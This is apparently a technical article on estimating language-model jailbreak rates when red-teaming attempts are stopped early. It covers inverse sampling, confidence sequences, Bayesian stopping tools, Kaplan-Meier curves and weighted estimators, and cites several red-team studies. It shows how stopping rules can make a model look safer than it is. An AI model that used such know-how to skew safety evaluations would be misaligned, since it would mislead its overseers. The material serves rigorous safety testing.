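For the rate within $K$ attempts, ending a prompt at its first jailbreak does no harm. A prompt that succeeds on its second attempt counts as a success whatever would have happened on the third. The evaluator also learns $T$ exactly whenever it is at most $K$, so the distribution of $T$ up to $K$ stays intact. (A false alarm by the judge would end a prompt too.)

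The savings are easy to calculate. Attempt $k$ takes place only if the first $k-1$ attempts failed, so a prompt uses on average

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}(1-p)^{k-1}=\frac{1-(1-p)^K}{p}$$

attempts. With a cap of ten in the two-group population, an easy prompt uses 2.0 attempts and a hard one 9.6. The average is 5.8 instead of 10.

The trouble starts when the evaluator uses the same record to estimate the single-attempt rate. One natural calculation divides all jailbreaks by all attempts. The average prompt yields 0.547 jailbreaks and uses 5.78 attempts, so with many prompts this pooled ratio approaches $0.547/5.78$, or 9.5%. Another natural calculation works out each prompt's own share of successful attempts and averages the shares. A prompt first jailbroken on attempt $k$ has a share of $1/k$, and a prompt that survives to the cap has a share of zero, so the expected share is

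$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{k}\,p(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

This is 69.3% for an easy prompt and 2.9% for a hard one, which average to 36.1%. The true single-attempt rate is 25.5%.

The pooled ratio is too low because it weights each prompt by the number of attempts it received. Easy prompts succeed quickly and drop out, so the hard half of the population receives 82.7% of the attempts, and the pooled ratio is $0.173\times0.5+0.827\times0.01\approx9.5\%$. Averaging the shares gives every prompt equal weight, but each share is too high because the evaluator stops right after a success and never sees the failures that might have followed. The first term of the sum is already $p$, so every later term is excess.

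Both errors grow with the cap:

| Cap on attempts | True rate within the cap | Jailbreaks divided by all attempts | Average of per-prompt shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 2 | 38.5% | 22.1% | 32.0% |
| 5 | 50.9% | 14.9% | 35.6% |
| 10 | 54.7% | 9.5% | 36.1% |
| 100 | 81.7% | 2.5% | 36.9% |

Testing more prompts does not remove the bias. If every prompt had $p=0.255$, the pooled ratio would approach the correct 25.5%, while the average share with a cap of ten attempts would be about 46%. The pooled ratio's error depends on how much $p(x)$ varies, so an evaluator who doesn't know the variation can't tell how large the error is.

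A simple alternative is to count only first attempts and report the share of prompts jailbroken on them. This estimate is unbiased because every prompt gets a first attempt, whatever happens afterwards, but it wastes most of the data. Testing 100 prompts under this stopping rule takes about 578 attempts, yet the standard error is 4.4 percentage points, the same as if the evaluator had made only 100. Making one attempt on each of 578 prompts would have reduced it to 1.8 points.

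No unbiased rule for scoring a single stopped prompt avoids this waste. Suppose a rule assigns the score $g(k)$ to a prompt first jailbroken on attempt $k$ and some other score to a prompt that survives. The expected score is a polynomial in $p$, and it equals $p$ for every possible $p$ only if $g(1)=1$ and all the other scores are zero.

### Waiting for another jailbreak

Continuing past the first jailbreak makes better estimators possible. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out the basic method for a different problem in *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (1945). He imagined counting 1,000 blood cells to find the frequency of one type. If the estimate were 20%, its standard error would be 1.3 percentage points, which is more precise than many purposes require. If it were 1%, the standard error would be 0.31 points, and the estimate would not differ significantly from one of 2%. Choosing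 a sensible sample size in advance therefore requires a rough idea of the frequency.

Inverse sampling fixes the number of successes instead. The evaluator continues until the $r$-th jailbreak, which arrives on attempt $N$, and estimates $p$ by

$$\hat p=\frac{r-1}{N-1}.$$

Haldane showed in *On a method of estimating frequencies* (1945) that this estimator is unbiased. The last attempt is always a jailbreak, so the formula leaves it out of both counts. The other $r-1$ jailbreaks are equally likely to fall anywhere among the first $N-1$ attempts, so the probability that the first attempt was one of them is $(r-1)/(N-1)$. Haldane's estimator therefore averages the first-attempt rule over all possible orders of the same results. Averaging keeps the expectation at $p$ and removes some of the noise. With $r=1$, only one order is possible, so the method needs at least two jailbreaks.

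The same reasoning applies when attempts are capped at $K$ per prompt. If a prompt reaches the cap with $s<r$ jailbreaks, its unbiased score is $s/K$. In the two-group population, stopping at the second jailbreak or the tenth attempt, whichever comes first, takes about 700 attempts for 100 prompts and gives a standard error of 3.3 points. Making all ten attempts at every prompt takes 1,000 attempts and reduces the standard error to 2.7 points.

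Without a cap on attempts, reaching two jailbreaks takes 4 attempts on average for an easy prompt and 200 for a hard one. The same 100 prompts would then use about 10,200 attempts, and the standard error would still be 3.3 points, because most of the extra attempts would go into measuring the hard prompts' low $p(x)$ very precisely.

### Giving up on prompts that resist

Suppose an evaluator plans ten attempts per prompt but stops testing a prompt after three failures and records it as safe. An easy prompt succeeds within three attempts with probability 87.5%, and a hard one with probability 3.0%. The evaluator reports a 45.2% jailbreak rate within ten attempts, but the true rate is 54.7%.

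The 45.2% figure is a sound estimate of the rate within 3 attempts, but the evaluator mislabels it as the rate within a larger number of attempts. About two thirds of the missing 9.5 points come from easy prompts that happened to fail three times, so three failures don't reliably identify a hard prompt. The gap grows with the number of attempts the reported rate is meant to cover. The rate within 100 attempts is 81.7%, but an evaluator who always stops after three failures would still report 45.2%.

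Counting dropped prompts as safe treats $T$ as infinite when the evaluator knows only that $T>3$. The single-attempt rate is less affected because every prompt still has a first attempt, so the share of first attempts that succeed is unbiased.

The problem is harder when red-teamers decide by feel when to give up. If they drop the hard prompts after three failures but try the easy ones up to ten times, they report 51.4%. This figure combines the hard prompts' rate within 3 attempts with the easy prompts' rate within 10, and nobody can interpret it without knowing how long the testers persisted with each prompt. Two models with identical $p(x)$ on every prompt would also appear 9.5 points apart if the testers stopped after three failures on one and after ten on the other. A model could therefore look safer simply because its firm-sounding refusals lead testers to give up sooner.

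Inverse-probability weighting or a Kaplan-Meier survival curve can correct for abandoned attacks in many designs. But if the evaluator dropped every prompt after three failures, neither method can show what would have happened on attempts 4 to 10, because there is no data on those attempts.

Even a good correction has limits under a strict budget. Cheng and colleagues consider $N$ planned runs of up to $K$ attempts each and a budget that can pay for only $m$ complete runs. They prove that, for some set of outcomes, the mean squared error of any estimator of the share of successful runs is at least

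$$\frac{(N-m)(N+2)}{6N^2(m+2)}.$$

For 100 prompts with ten planned attempts each and a budget of 300 attempts, $m$ is 30 and the typical error is at least 6.1 points. The bad case is again that jailbreaks come only on the last attempt. This may be unusual for plain repeated attempts, but it is easier to imagine in a conversation where the attacker spends several turns preparing a request. They also caution against treating a method's efficiency as evidence that the unobserved runs contained no failures.

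### Ending the campaign at a jailbreak

The decision to stop can also apply to the test as a whole. Suppose an evaluator draws a new prompt for every attempt, the true single-attempt rate is 1%, and the test ends at the first jailbreak. If that comes on attempt $T$, the obvious report is one jailbreak in $T$ attempts. Its average over repeated tests is

$$E\!\left[\frac1T\right]=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac1k\,p(1-p)^{k-1}=\frac{p\ln(1/p)}{1-p},$$

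which is 4.7% for $p=0.01$. This is the per-prompt share from before, without a cap.

Most individual estimates are much lower than the 4.7% average. The median test lasts 69 attempts and gives a rate of 1.4%. The average is high because a few tests succeed almost at once and give very high rates, such as 100% after a jailbreak on the first attempt. Fewer than a tenth of the tests end within ten attempts, but they contribute 2.9 of the 4.7 percentage points.

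Waiting for more jailbreaks reduces the bias. If the test ends at the $r$-th jailbreak, the reported rate $r/N$ averages 1.9% for $r=2$ and 1.1% for $r=10$. *Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means* (2007) also warns that this estimator's bias can be considerable when the required number of successes is small. Haldane's estimator, $(r-1)/(N-1)$, is unbiased.

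Inverse sampling suits a whole campaign better than single prompts, because it controls the error relative to the rate. *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (Mendo and Hernando, 2008) cites the result that for $r\ge3$ the variance of Haldane's estimator is below $p^2/(r-2)$, whatever the true rate $p$ is. Stopping at the twelfth jailbreak therefore keeps the standard error below 32% of the true rate. It also keeps the average absolute error below 24% of the true rate, by a formula in *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling* (Mendo, 2010). If the twelfth jailbreak comes on the 600th prompt, the estimate is $11/599$, or 1.8%, with a standard error of about 0.6 points.

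Mendo and Hernando also found the estimator that guarantees the smallest factor of error for a given number of jailbreaks and confidence level. With ten jailbreaks, its estimate is within a factor of 1.88 of the true rate with at least 95% confidence.

The drawback is that the evaluator can't predict how many attempts the test will take. The average is $r/p$, so finding twelve jailbreaks takes about 47 attempts at a rate of 25.5%, 1,200 at 1% and 12,000 at 0.1%. If the model never produces unsafe output, the test never ends. An evaluator with a strict budget therefore needs a cap of $K$ attempts here too, and the score is $s/K$ if the test reaches it.

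### Repeated looks at an interval

Many campaigns end on a less definite signal than a jailbreak count. Suppose an evaluator recomputes an ordinary 95% interval after every batch of prompts and stops once the whole interval lies below some acceptable rate. Each interval has about a 5% chance of missing the true rate, but the chance that at least one misses grows with the number of looks. For normally distributed averages and equally spaced looks, that chance is 14% with five looks, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred. With unlimited testing, a miss is eventually certain.

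An interval that misses the true rate is most harmful when it is also the reason for stopping. If the true rate is exactly at the acceptable limit, an evaluator who checks ten times and stops at the first interval entirely below the limit will wrongly declare success about 10% of the time. An estimate that is too low by chance can end the test, while one that is too high leads to more testing, which may bring it down.

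A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals $C_1,C_2,\ldots$, one for each sample size, that satisfies

$$P(\mu\in C_n\ \text{for every } n\ge1)\ge1-\alpha.$$

An ordinary interval has to contain the truth with this probability only at a sample size the evaluator chose in advance. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, note that the stronger condition is equivalent to the interval being valid at any stopping time. With such an interval, the evaluator can check the results after every prompt and stop for any reason they suggest.

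The simplest construction, which *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) sets out, divides the permitted error probability $\alpha$ among all sample sizes. At a fixed $n$, Hoeffding's inequality gives the interval $\hat\mu\pm\sqrt{\ln(2/\alpha)/(2n)}$ for an average of values between 0 and 1. If we replace $\alpha$ with $\alpha/(n(n+1))$ at each sample size, the error probabilities add up to $\alpha$ over all $n$, so the chance that any interval ever misses the true mean is at most $\alpha$. This is easy to prove, but it makes the intervals wider than necessary because it adds the chances of missing at neighboring sample sizes, even though those misses mostly happen together.

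Waudby-Smith and Ramdas get narrower intervals by imagining a gambler who bets against each candidate value $m$ of the rate. The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each result at odds that would be fair if $m$ were the true rate. If $m$ is the true rate, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the probability of ever reaching $1/\alpha$ units is at most $\alpha$. The evaluator therefore drops $m$ once the gambler betting against it has $1/\alpha$ units, which is 20 units for 95% confidence. The values that remain form the confidence sequence.

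For yes-or-no outcomes, a simple gambler predicts after $s$ jailbreaks in $n$ prompts that the next one will succeed with probability $(s+1)/(n+2)$, and bets accordingly. The money bet against $m$ after $n$ prompts is then

$$\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{s}m^s(1-m)^{n-s}}.$$

With 255 jailbreaks in 1,000 prompts, the gambler has about 5 units against a rate of 30% and about 53 against a rate of 31%. The evaluator keeps 30% as a possible value and drops 31%. The cost of being able to stop at any time is visible in the widths:

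| 95% interval after 255 jailbreaks in 1,000 prompts | Range | Valid at any stopping time |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 22.9% to 28.3% | No |
| Hoeffding, fixed sample size | 21.2% to 29.8% | No |
| Hoeffding, error divided over sample sizes | 16.1% to 34.9% | Yes |
| Betting | 20.8% to 30.6% | Yes |

The betting interval is about 1.8 times as wide as the Wilson interval. At this rate, the evaluator would need about 3,700 prompts to make the betting interval as narrow as the Wilson interval is with 1,000. More careful betting may narrow the gap, but an evaluator who knows the sample size in advance and will not stop before reaching it has little reason to use the betting interval.

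In the common case where no jailbreak has occurred, the evaluator can check the upper bound after every prompt and stop at any point without loosening it. A gambler can bet everything on each response being safe, so that the money against $m$ grows by a factor of $1/(1-m)$ with each safe response. After 300 safe responses, it exceeds 20 units for every rate above about 1%, which gives the same upper bound as a fixed sample of 300. The gambler loses everything at the first jailbreak, so the bound can't improve after that, but the rates already excluded stay excluded.

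Confidence sequences still require each new observation to have expectation $\mu$ given all earlier observations. A fresh random prompt satisfies this condition, but a second attempt at the same prompt does not, because the first result gives information about that prompt's $p(x)$. As with standard errors, the remedy is to enter one value per prompt, such as its share of successes in a fixed number of attempts. If stopping at the first jailbreak distorts the per-prompt shares, the confidence sequence will converge to the wrong number.

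The guarantee also covers only the interval. The observed share when testing stops can still be biased, so the evaluator should report the interval alongside it.

Some evaluators also use earlier results to decide which questions to ask next. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared several such rules on synthetic test sets using two kinds of confidence sequence. Uniform sampling sometimes did better than the more adaptive rules, so choosing questions adaptively does not guarantee an earlier stop.

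### Bayesian stopping rules

A Bayesian analysis deals with optional stopping differently. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates before any testing, and uses the results to update it to a posterior distribution. A 97% credible interval is a range that holds 97% of the posterior probability. The posterior depends on the prior and the observed results, but not on why the evaluator stopped. Statisticians call this the Stopping Rule Principle.

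The principle does not guarantee that an estimate will be right on average at any particular true rate. Suppose the prior treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely and the test ends at the first jailbreak. The posterior mean is then $2/(T+2)$, the same as if the evaluator had planned $T$ attempts and found one jailbreak. But if the true rate is 1%, this estimate averages 6.4% over repeated tests, which is even further off than $1/T$. This happens because the analysis is right on average over rates drawn from the prior, and this prior puts nearly all its weight on rates far above 1%.

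*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a Bayesian stopping tool developed at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It can stop repeating a single prompt or stop testing a whole group of prompts. For yes-or-no results, the group model assumes that each prompt has its own success probability, drawn from a common distribution, so the estimate for a prompt with few attempts also uses results from the others. By default, testing ends when the 97% credible interval is less than 5 points wide. It can also end when the interval has almost stopped narrowing, even if it is still wide.

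Pilditch tested optstop by running nine evaluations to the end, each with about 200 items run ten times each, and recording where the tool would have stopped. It would have skipped 57% to 97% of the trials, and the early scores differed from the full scores by an average of 0.6 points on a 100-point scale. With yes-or-no scoring, it would have stopped after 318 of 2,000 trials when the success rate was about 5%, and after 815 of 1,980 when it was about 50%.

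These figures show that a 5-point interval needed fewer than 2,000 trials, but not that adaptive stopping uses each trial better. When Pilditch took fixed samples of the same sizes in random order, their averages for yes-or-no scores also came within 1.7 points of the full result. The tool's advantage is that the evaluator doesn't have to know the right sample size beforehand. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar saving from a different sequential method, which cut computing costs by 80% on a leaderboard of vision-language models, with an allowance of 2.5 points in interval width.

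Pilditch states that the width rule guarantees a narrow interval but does not guarantee that the interval will contain the true rate in 97% of repeated evaluations. In simulations, nominal 94% intervals from the group model contained the true population rate only about 80% of the time. Stopping early can't have caused this shortfall, because the simulations used fixed sample sizes. Pilditch attributes it to small samples and to the model's indirect way of estimating the population average.

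The variance formula for repeated attempts suggests a more specific reason. The tool's interval is for the average success probability of the tested prompts, which is the rate on a fixed benchmark, but the simulation compared that interval with the rate in the wider population of prompts. With the simulated spread in difficulty and ten attempts per prompt, the choice of prompts contributes as much variance as the randomness of the responses. An interval that leaves out the variance from the choice of prompts would contain the population rate about 82% of the time, close to what Pilditch found. If this explanation is right, the intervals are reasonable for a fixed benchmark but too narrow for a claim about all prompts of that kind.

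The Stopping Rule Principle does not cover every part of optstop either. Pilditch acknowledges that the principle strictly requires a fixed prior, but for a single prompt, optstop recalculates the prior from that prompt's own results. This prior matters less as attempts accumulate, and the decision to stop a whole group uses a standard fixed prior.

Low jailbreak rates are the hardest case. An interval 5 points wide can't distinguish a 1% rate from a 4% rate, so the default precision is too coarse for a well-defended model. *Optimal stopping*, AISI's account of the tool, also says early stopping is most dangerous when successes are rare. As a safeguard, when the estimated rate is below 1%, the tool multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target.

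Pilditch tested this safeguard on simulated data with a true rate of 0.65%. The tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7% without the safeguard, but continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8% with it. The test applied the safeguard to estimated rates up to 10%, while the default limit is 1%. If the tool had used the default limit and checked it against the 2.7% estimate, the safeguard would not have started. An evaluator who expects a low rate should probably raise the default limit.

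The model also limits each prompt's success probability to between 0.25% and 99.75% for numerical stability. It therefore can't estimate a group's rate as lower than 0.25%, and in the simulations where the true rate was zero, none of its intervals included zero.

The order of the prompts can distort the estimate whatever the true jailbreak rate is. A test that stops early covers only the prompts that came first, and the evaluation software that runs optstop does not shuffle prompts unless the evaluator asks for it. If a file listed the easy half of the two-group population first, the tool could reach its precision target before it tried any hard prompts, and the evaluator would report a single-attempt rate near 50% instead of 25.5%.

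## How can unfinished attacks be counted without bias?

If an evaluator abandons a prompt after three failed attempts, counting it as safe makes the estimated jailbreak rate too low. Deleting it makes the estimate too high, because only prompts that have not yet produced a jailbreak are deleted. A better method uses the attacks that continued to estimate how the stopped ones would have gone. The Kaplan-Meier estimator does this when stopping is unrelated to jailbreak risk. Inverse-probability weighting also works when the two are related, as long as the evaluator sets and records the stopping probabilities.

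### The Kaplan-Meier curve

Suppose an evaluator plans three attempts on each of 20 prompts, but server failures end four attacks after the first attempt and three more after the second.

| Attempt | Prompts tried | Jailbreaks | Share of tried prompts that succeed | Share surviving so far | Attacks lost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 20.0% | 80.0% | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 25.0% | 60.0% | 3 |
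| 3 | 6 | 1 | 16.7% | 50.0% | none |

Eight of the 20 attacks end in a jailbreak, and seven are lost. Treating the lost attacks as safe gives a jailbreak rate of 8/20, or 40%, and leaving them out gives 8/13, or 62%. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is 50%. It takes the share of prompts that survive each attempt, counting only the prompts tried on that attempt, and multiplies these shares to estimate the proportion that survive every attempt: $0.80\times0.75\times0.833=0.50$. The jailbreak rate is the remaining 50%. A lost attack therefore counts up to its last attempt and is excluded afterwards.

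In general, let $n_k$ be the number of prompts tried on attempt $k$ and $d_k$ the number that succeed on it. The estimated probability of surviving $s$ attempts is

$$\hat S(s)=\prod_{k=1}^{s}\left(1-\frac{d_k}{n_k}\right),$$

and the estimated jailbreak rate within $s$ attempts is $1-\hat S(s)$. The usual standard error comes from Greenwood's formula:

$$\widehat{SE}=\hat S(s)\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{s}\frac{d_k}{n_k(n_k-d_k)}}.$$

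For the 20 prompts, the standard error is 13.6 percentage points. It would have been 11.2 points if all 20 attacks had run to the end and half had succeeded, so the server failures made the estimate somewhat less precise. A normal interval around $\hat S$ can extend below 0 or above 1. Talokar and colleagues avoid this by computing the interval for $\log(-\log \hat S)$ and converting the endpoints back. Here, that gives a 95% interval from 28% to 78% for the jailbreak rate.

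The method requires that, among prompts that have survived the same number of attempts, those the evaluator drops are as likely to succeed later as those it keeps. Server failures usually meet this condition. A rule that drops a random half of the surviving prompts after three failures also meets it. In the two-group population, the curve under that rule still converges to 54.7%, the true rate within 10 attempts.

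Testers who use their own judgment about when to stop usually violate the assumption that stopping is unrelated to a prompt's difficulty. When testers gave up only on the hard prompts after three failures, counting those prompts as safe gave 51.4%, a little below the truth. The Kaplan-Meier estimate for the same attacks is 99.6%, which is much further from the truth. Every prompt still under attack after the third attempt is easy, so attacks succeed on half of the remaining prompts at each step, and the formula applies that success rate to the abandoned hard prompts too.

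Talokar and colleagues used Kaplan-Meier curves for their attacks on software agents, which covered 176 prompts. Every unfinished attack ended at the same point, after the tenth plan. In that design, the prompts tried with plan $k+1$ are exactly those that survived plan $k$, so $n_{k+1}=n_k-d_k$ and the product telescopes:

$$\hat S(s)=\frac{n_2}{n_1}\cdot\frac{n_3}{n_2}\cdots\frac{n_{s+1}}{n_s}=\frac{n_{s+1}}{n_1}.$$

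Here the Kaplan-Meier estimate is just the observed fraction of prompts that survived, and Greenwood's formula reduces to the binomial standard error. Kaplan-Meier would start to matter if some attacks had crashed after, say, the fourth plan. The binomial formula treats the prompts as independent, but the 176 prompts are four variants of each of 44 tasks, so the intervals are probably too narrow for a claim about a wider population of tasks.

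The share $d_k/n_k$ estimates the hazard, the chance that attempt $k$ succeeds when all earlier ones have failed. A Cox model compares hazards between conditions and handles unfinished attacks in the same way. Talokar and colleagues used one to compare languages, giving each harmful task its own baseline hazard and estimating one multiplier per language, relative to English, across all tasks. The 95% interval for the multiplier was 1.18 to 2.08 for Urdu on Gemini 3 Flash, and 0.44 to 0.74 for Telugu on Qwen3-Next. They attribute the low Telugu figure mainly to faulty tool use, so a lower hazard doesn't necessarily mean a model is better at refusing.

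### Weighting each observed jailbreak

An evaluator can save attempts by dropping the unpromising attacks first, but this breaks the Kaplan-Meier condition. To get around this, the evaluator can randomize the decision. After each failed turn, the evaluator looks at the conversation so far, chooses and records a probability of continuing, and draws a random number to decide whether to continue. A firm refusal might get a probability of 0.3, and a hesitant answer 0.9.

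Let $q_s$ be the probability of continuing to turn $s$ after a failure on turn $s-1$, with $q_1=1$. It may depend on anything recorded in the first $s-1$ turns. The probability of having continued to turn $t$ is then

$$G_t=q_1q_2\cdots q_t.$$

Inverse-probability weighting gives an attack a score of $1/G_t$ if the evaluator observes its first jailbreak at turn $t$, and a score of zero if the evaluator observes none. The estimated jailbreak rate within $K$ turns is the average score over all $n$ prompts:

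$$\hat R=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbf 1\{\text{jailbreak } i \text{ observed by turn } K\}}{G_{i,T_i}}.$$

To see that this estimator is unbiased, imagine that every conversation runs to its first jailbreak or to turn $K$, whether or not the evaluator watches. Fix one such transcript. If its first jailbreak comes at turn $t$, the evaluator sees it only when every draw up to that point says to continue, which has probability $G_t$. The expected score is therefore

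$$G_t\times\frac{1}{G_t}=1.$$

A transcript with no jailbreak by turn $K$ always scores zero. So the expected score equals the true outcome for every transcript, and its average over prompts and transcripts is $P(T\le K)$.

The proof doesn't require the turns to be independent. It also allows stopping to depend on how the conversation is going, because the recorded probability accounts for this. Davidov and colleagues use a less flexible design, in which the cap may depend on the prompt but not on the responses. Their weights use the probability of reaching a given attempt for that prompt, so they would be wrong if the cap also depended on the responses.

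However, the draws must not influence the conversation. If an automated attacker is told that its next turn is the last, it may attack more aggressively. The transcript would then depend on the stopping decision, and the argument would no longer hold.

### Missing and unknown probabilities

The proof also fails if $G_t=0$ for a transcript that contains a jailbreak at turn $t$. The evaluator can never see that jailbreak, so its expected score is zero instead of one. If the evaluator always drops the hard prompts after three failures and always continues with the easy ones, every observed jailbreak has a weight of one, and the estimate again averages 51.4%. The evaluator can't recover the missing 3.3 points from the data. Every dropped prompt might have succeeded on the fourth attempt, so the data are consistent with any rate from 51.4% to almost 100%.

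A different problem arises when testers choose which attacks to continue without recording how they chose, because each attack had a probability of being continued but nobody knows what it was. Suppose testers sense which prompts are easy. After three failures, they continue with 80% of the easy prompts and 20% of the hard ones, but record only whether they continued. An analyst sees that they continued with 26.8% of these prompts and counts each late jailbreak as $1/0.268$, or 3.7. The estimate averages 66.2%. The correct weights, 1.25 for easy prompts and 5 for hard ones, would bring the average back to 54.7%.

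Testers can still use their intuition if they express it before the draw. A tester might mark each conversation as promising or unpromising, and a program could then continue promising ones with probability 0.8 and unpromising ones with probability 0.2. The estimate remains unbiased even if the intuition is wrong, because the probabilities are known. If a tester overrides the program, that attack no longer has a known weight.

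### The cost of stopping early

In the two-group population, suppose every prompt gets three attempts. If all three fail, the evaluator continues to attempt 10 with probability 0.25, stopping sooner if the prompt succeeds. A jailbreak on attempts 1 to 3 counts as one, and a later jailbreak counts as four. On average, 45.2% of prompts succeed within three attempts. Another 9.5% would succeed on attempts 4 to 10, and the evaluator sees a quarter of those. The estimate therefore averages

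$$45.2\%+4\times0.25\times9.5\%=54.7\%,$$

which is the true rate.

The estimate is unstable because the evaluator observes so few late jailbreaks. Out of 100 prompts, about 55 have not produced a jailbreak after three attempts. The evaluator continues about 14 of those, and on average 2.4 succeed. One more or one fewer late jailbreak changes the estimate by four percentage points. The formula also does not cap the estimate at 100%.

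The size of this effect follows from the variance. An observed jailbreak has a squared score of $1/G_T^2$ and occurs with probability $G_T$, so its expected squared score is $1/G_T$. Writing $R$ for the true rate, this gives

$$n\operatorname{Var}(\hat R)=R(1-R)+E\left[\mathbf 1\{T\le K\}\left(\frac1{G_T}-1\right)\right].$$

The first term is the binomial variance if the evaluator finished every attack. The second is the variance added by stopping some of them early. With a continuation probability of 0.25, the second term is $0.095\times3=0.285$, which more than doubles the total variance from 0.248 to 0.533.

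Stopping early also saves attempts, which the evaluator can spend on more prompts. If a prompt costs $c$ attempts on average and contributes variance $v$, a budget of $B$ attempts covers about $B/c$ prompts and gives a variance of $vc/B$. The product of variance and cost therefore determines which design is better:

| Probability of continuing after three failures | Variance per prompt | Attempts per prompt | Variance times cost | Standard error with 1,000 attempts |
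|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (finish every attack) | 0.248 | 5.78 | 1.43 | 3.8 points |
| 0.65 | 0.299 | 4.58 | 1.37 | 3.7 points |
| 0.25 | 0.533 | 3.22 | 1.71 | 4.1 points |

With a continuation probability of 0.25, a budget of 1,000 attempts covers 311 prompts instead of 173, but matching the precision of finishing every attack would take about 20% more attempts. The best single value for this population is 0.65, which needs only about 4% fewer attempts than finishing every attack. All three designs are unbiased, so choosing between them requires another criterion, such as precision.

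The Kaplan-Meier estimator is also valid here, because every surviving prompt has the same chance of continuing, and it does somewhat better than the weighted estimator. Suppose 55 of 100 prompts survive three attempts and 18 of them continue, instead of the expected 14. The weighted estimator still counts each late jailbreak as four, although each continuing attack represents only about three surviving prompts. The Kaplan-Meier estimator uses the actual ratio, $55/18$. With a continuation probability of 0.25, this lowers the large-sample product of variance and cost from 1.71 to 1.55. However, the Kaplan-Meier estimate is biased when the continuation probability varies with risk.

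The weights can grow quickly in long conversations. An evaluator who continues with probability 0.8 after every failed turn reaches turn 10 in only 13% of the attacks that haven't succeeded by then, so a jailbreak there counts as 7.5. With a probability of 0.5, it would count as 512. Davidov and colleagues have the same problem when they use weights to calibrate a lower predictive bound, which is a number of attempts that a new prompt should survive with a chosen probability. Their guarantee becomes looser as the largest possible weight increases, and under a simplifying assumption, the variance of their error estimate rises linearly with the average weight. They therefore cap the largest weight and choose a design that keeps the average low.

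### Adding a prediction

Plain weighting gives an abandoned attack a score of zero for the turns it missed, even if the conversation strongly suggested that a jailbreak was near. The evaluator can use that evidence by predicting the outcome before the draw, then using the attacks that continue to correct the prediction.

Take a prompt that has survived three attempts. Let $Y$ be 1 if it would succeed on attempts 4 to 10 and 0 otherwise, let $f$ be the predicted probability that $Y=1$, and let $\pi$ be the probability of continuing. The draw $\xi$ is 1 if the evaluator continues and 0 if not. The corrected score is

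$$f+\frac{\xi}{\pi}(Y-f).$$

An abandoned prompt is scored with the prediction $f$, and a continued prompt with $f$ plus the prediction error, which is scaled up to represent the abandoned prompts. Since $\xi/\pi$ averages 1, the expected score is $f+(Y-f)=Y$, so the estimate is unbiased even if the predictor is poor. The prediction only has to be fixed before the draw, without using the outcome it will help estimate. A predictor trained on earlier prompts meets this requirement.

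The accuracy of the predictor does affect the variance. The price of stopping is now the average of $(Y-f)^2(1/\pi-1)$ over prompts that reach the draw, multiplied by the share of prompts that reach it. In the two-group population, an easy prompt that has survived three attempts succeeds on attempts 4 to 10 with probability 99.2%, and a hard one with probability 6.8%. The average over all surviving prompts is 17.3%, because most of them are hard. With a continuation probability of 0.25, different predictors give:

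| Prediction for prompts that survive three attempts | Variance per prompt | Variance times cost | Standard error with 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.533 | 1.71 | 4.1 points |
| 17.3% for every prompt | 0.483 | 1.55 | 3.9 points |
| 99.2% for easy prompts, 6.8% for hard ones | 0.341 | 1.10 | 3.3 points |
| 6.8% for easy prompts, 99.2% for hard ones | 1.745 | 5.61 | 7.5 points |

A predictor that distinguishes easy prompts from hard ones makes early stopping worthwhile, since finishing every attack gives 1.43. The constant prediction of 17.3% performs as well as Kaplan-Meier, which in effect estimates that constant from the data. The last predictor reverses the two groups. Its estimate is still unbiased, but so noisy that the evaluator would need almost four times as many attempts as with finished attacks. It makes sense to check a predictor on results from an earlier campaign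 before relying on it.

Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, use the same correction in PROBE, a method for predicting how many steps an agent needs to complete a task. They write it as the weighted result plus $f(1-\xi/\pi)$, which shows that the added term averages zero. They also require every probability of observing the outcome to stay above a fixed positive minimum, which limits the weights. For a given stopping design, the variance is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability of the event given what the evaluator already knows.

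### Choosing prompts with unequal probabilities

The evaluator can make the same kind of random decision before the first attempt. In a large pool of prompts, some outcomes may be almost certain and others hard to predict. Testing more of the unpredictable prompts can save attempts, and weighting the results can correct for their overrepresentation.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, developed this idea for surveys and scientific data, where labels are expensive. For a pool of $N$ prompts, their estimator is

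$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(x_i)+\frac{\xi_i}{\pi(x_i)}\big(Y_i-f(x_i)\big)\right),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is now the predicted outcome for prompt $i$, $\pi(x_i)$ is the probability of testing it and $\xi_i$ is 1 if the evaluator tests it. The outcome $Y_i$ can be a single attempt or a whole attack of $K$ attempts. If the pool is a random sample from a larger population, the variance is

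$$\frac1N\left(\operatorname{Var}(Y)+E\left[(Y-f(X))^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi(X)}-1\right)\right]\right).$$

The first part comes from the choice of the pool and would remain even if the evaluator tested every prompt in it. The second comes from testing only some of those prompts. For a fixed expected number of tests, the best $\pi(x)$ is proportional to the typical size of the prediction error at $x$, $\sqrt{E[(Y-f(X))^2\mid X=x]}$.

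For a single attempt and a perfect prediction $f(x)=p(x)$, this is $\sqrt{p(x)(1-p(x))}$. The rule therefore favors prompts with $p(x)$ near one half, rather than those most likely to produce a jailbreak. Once the predictor has identified a prompt that always succeeds, that prompt is as uninformative as one that never does.

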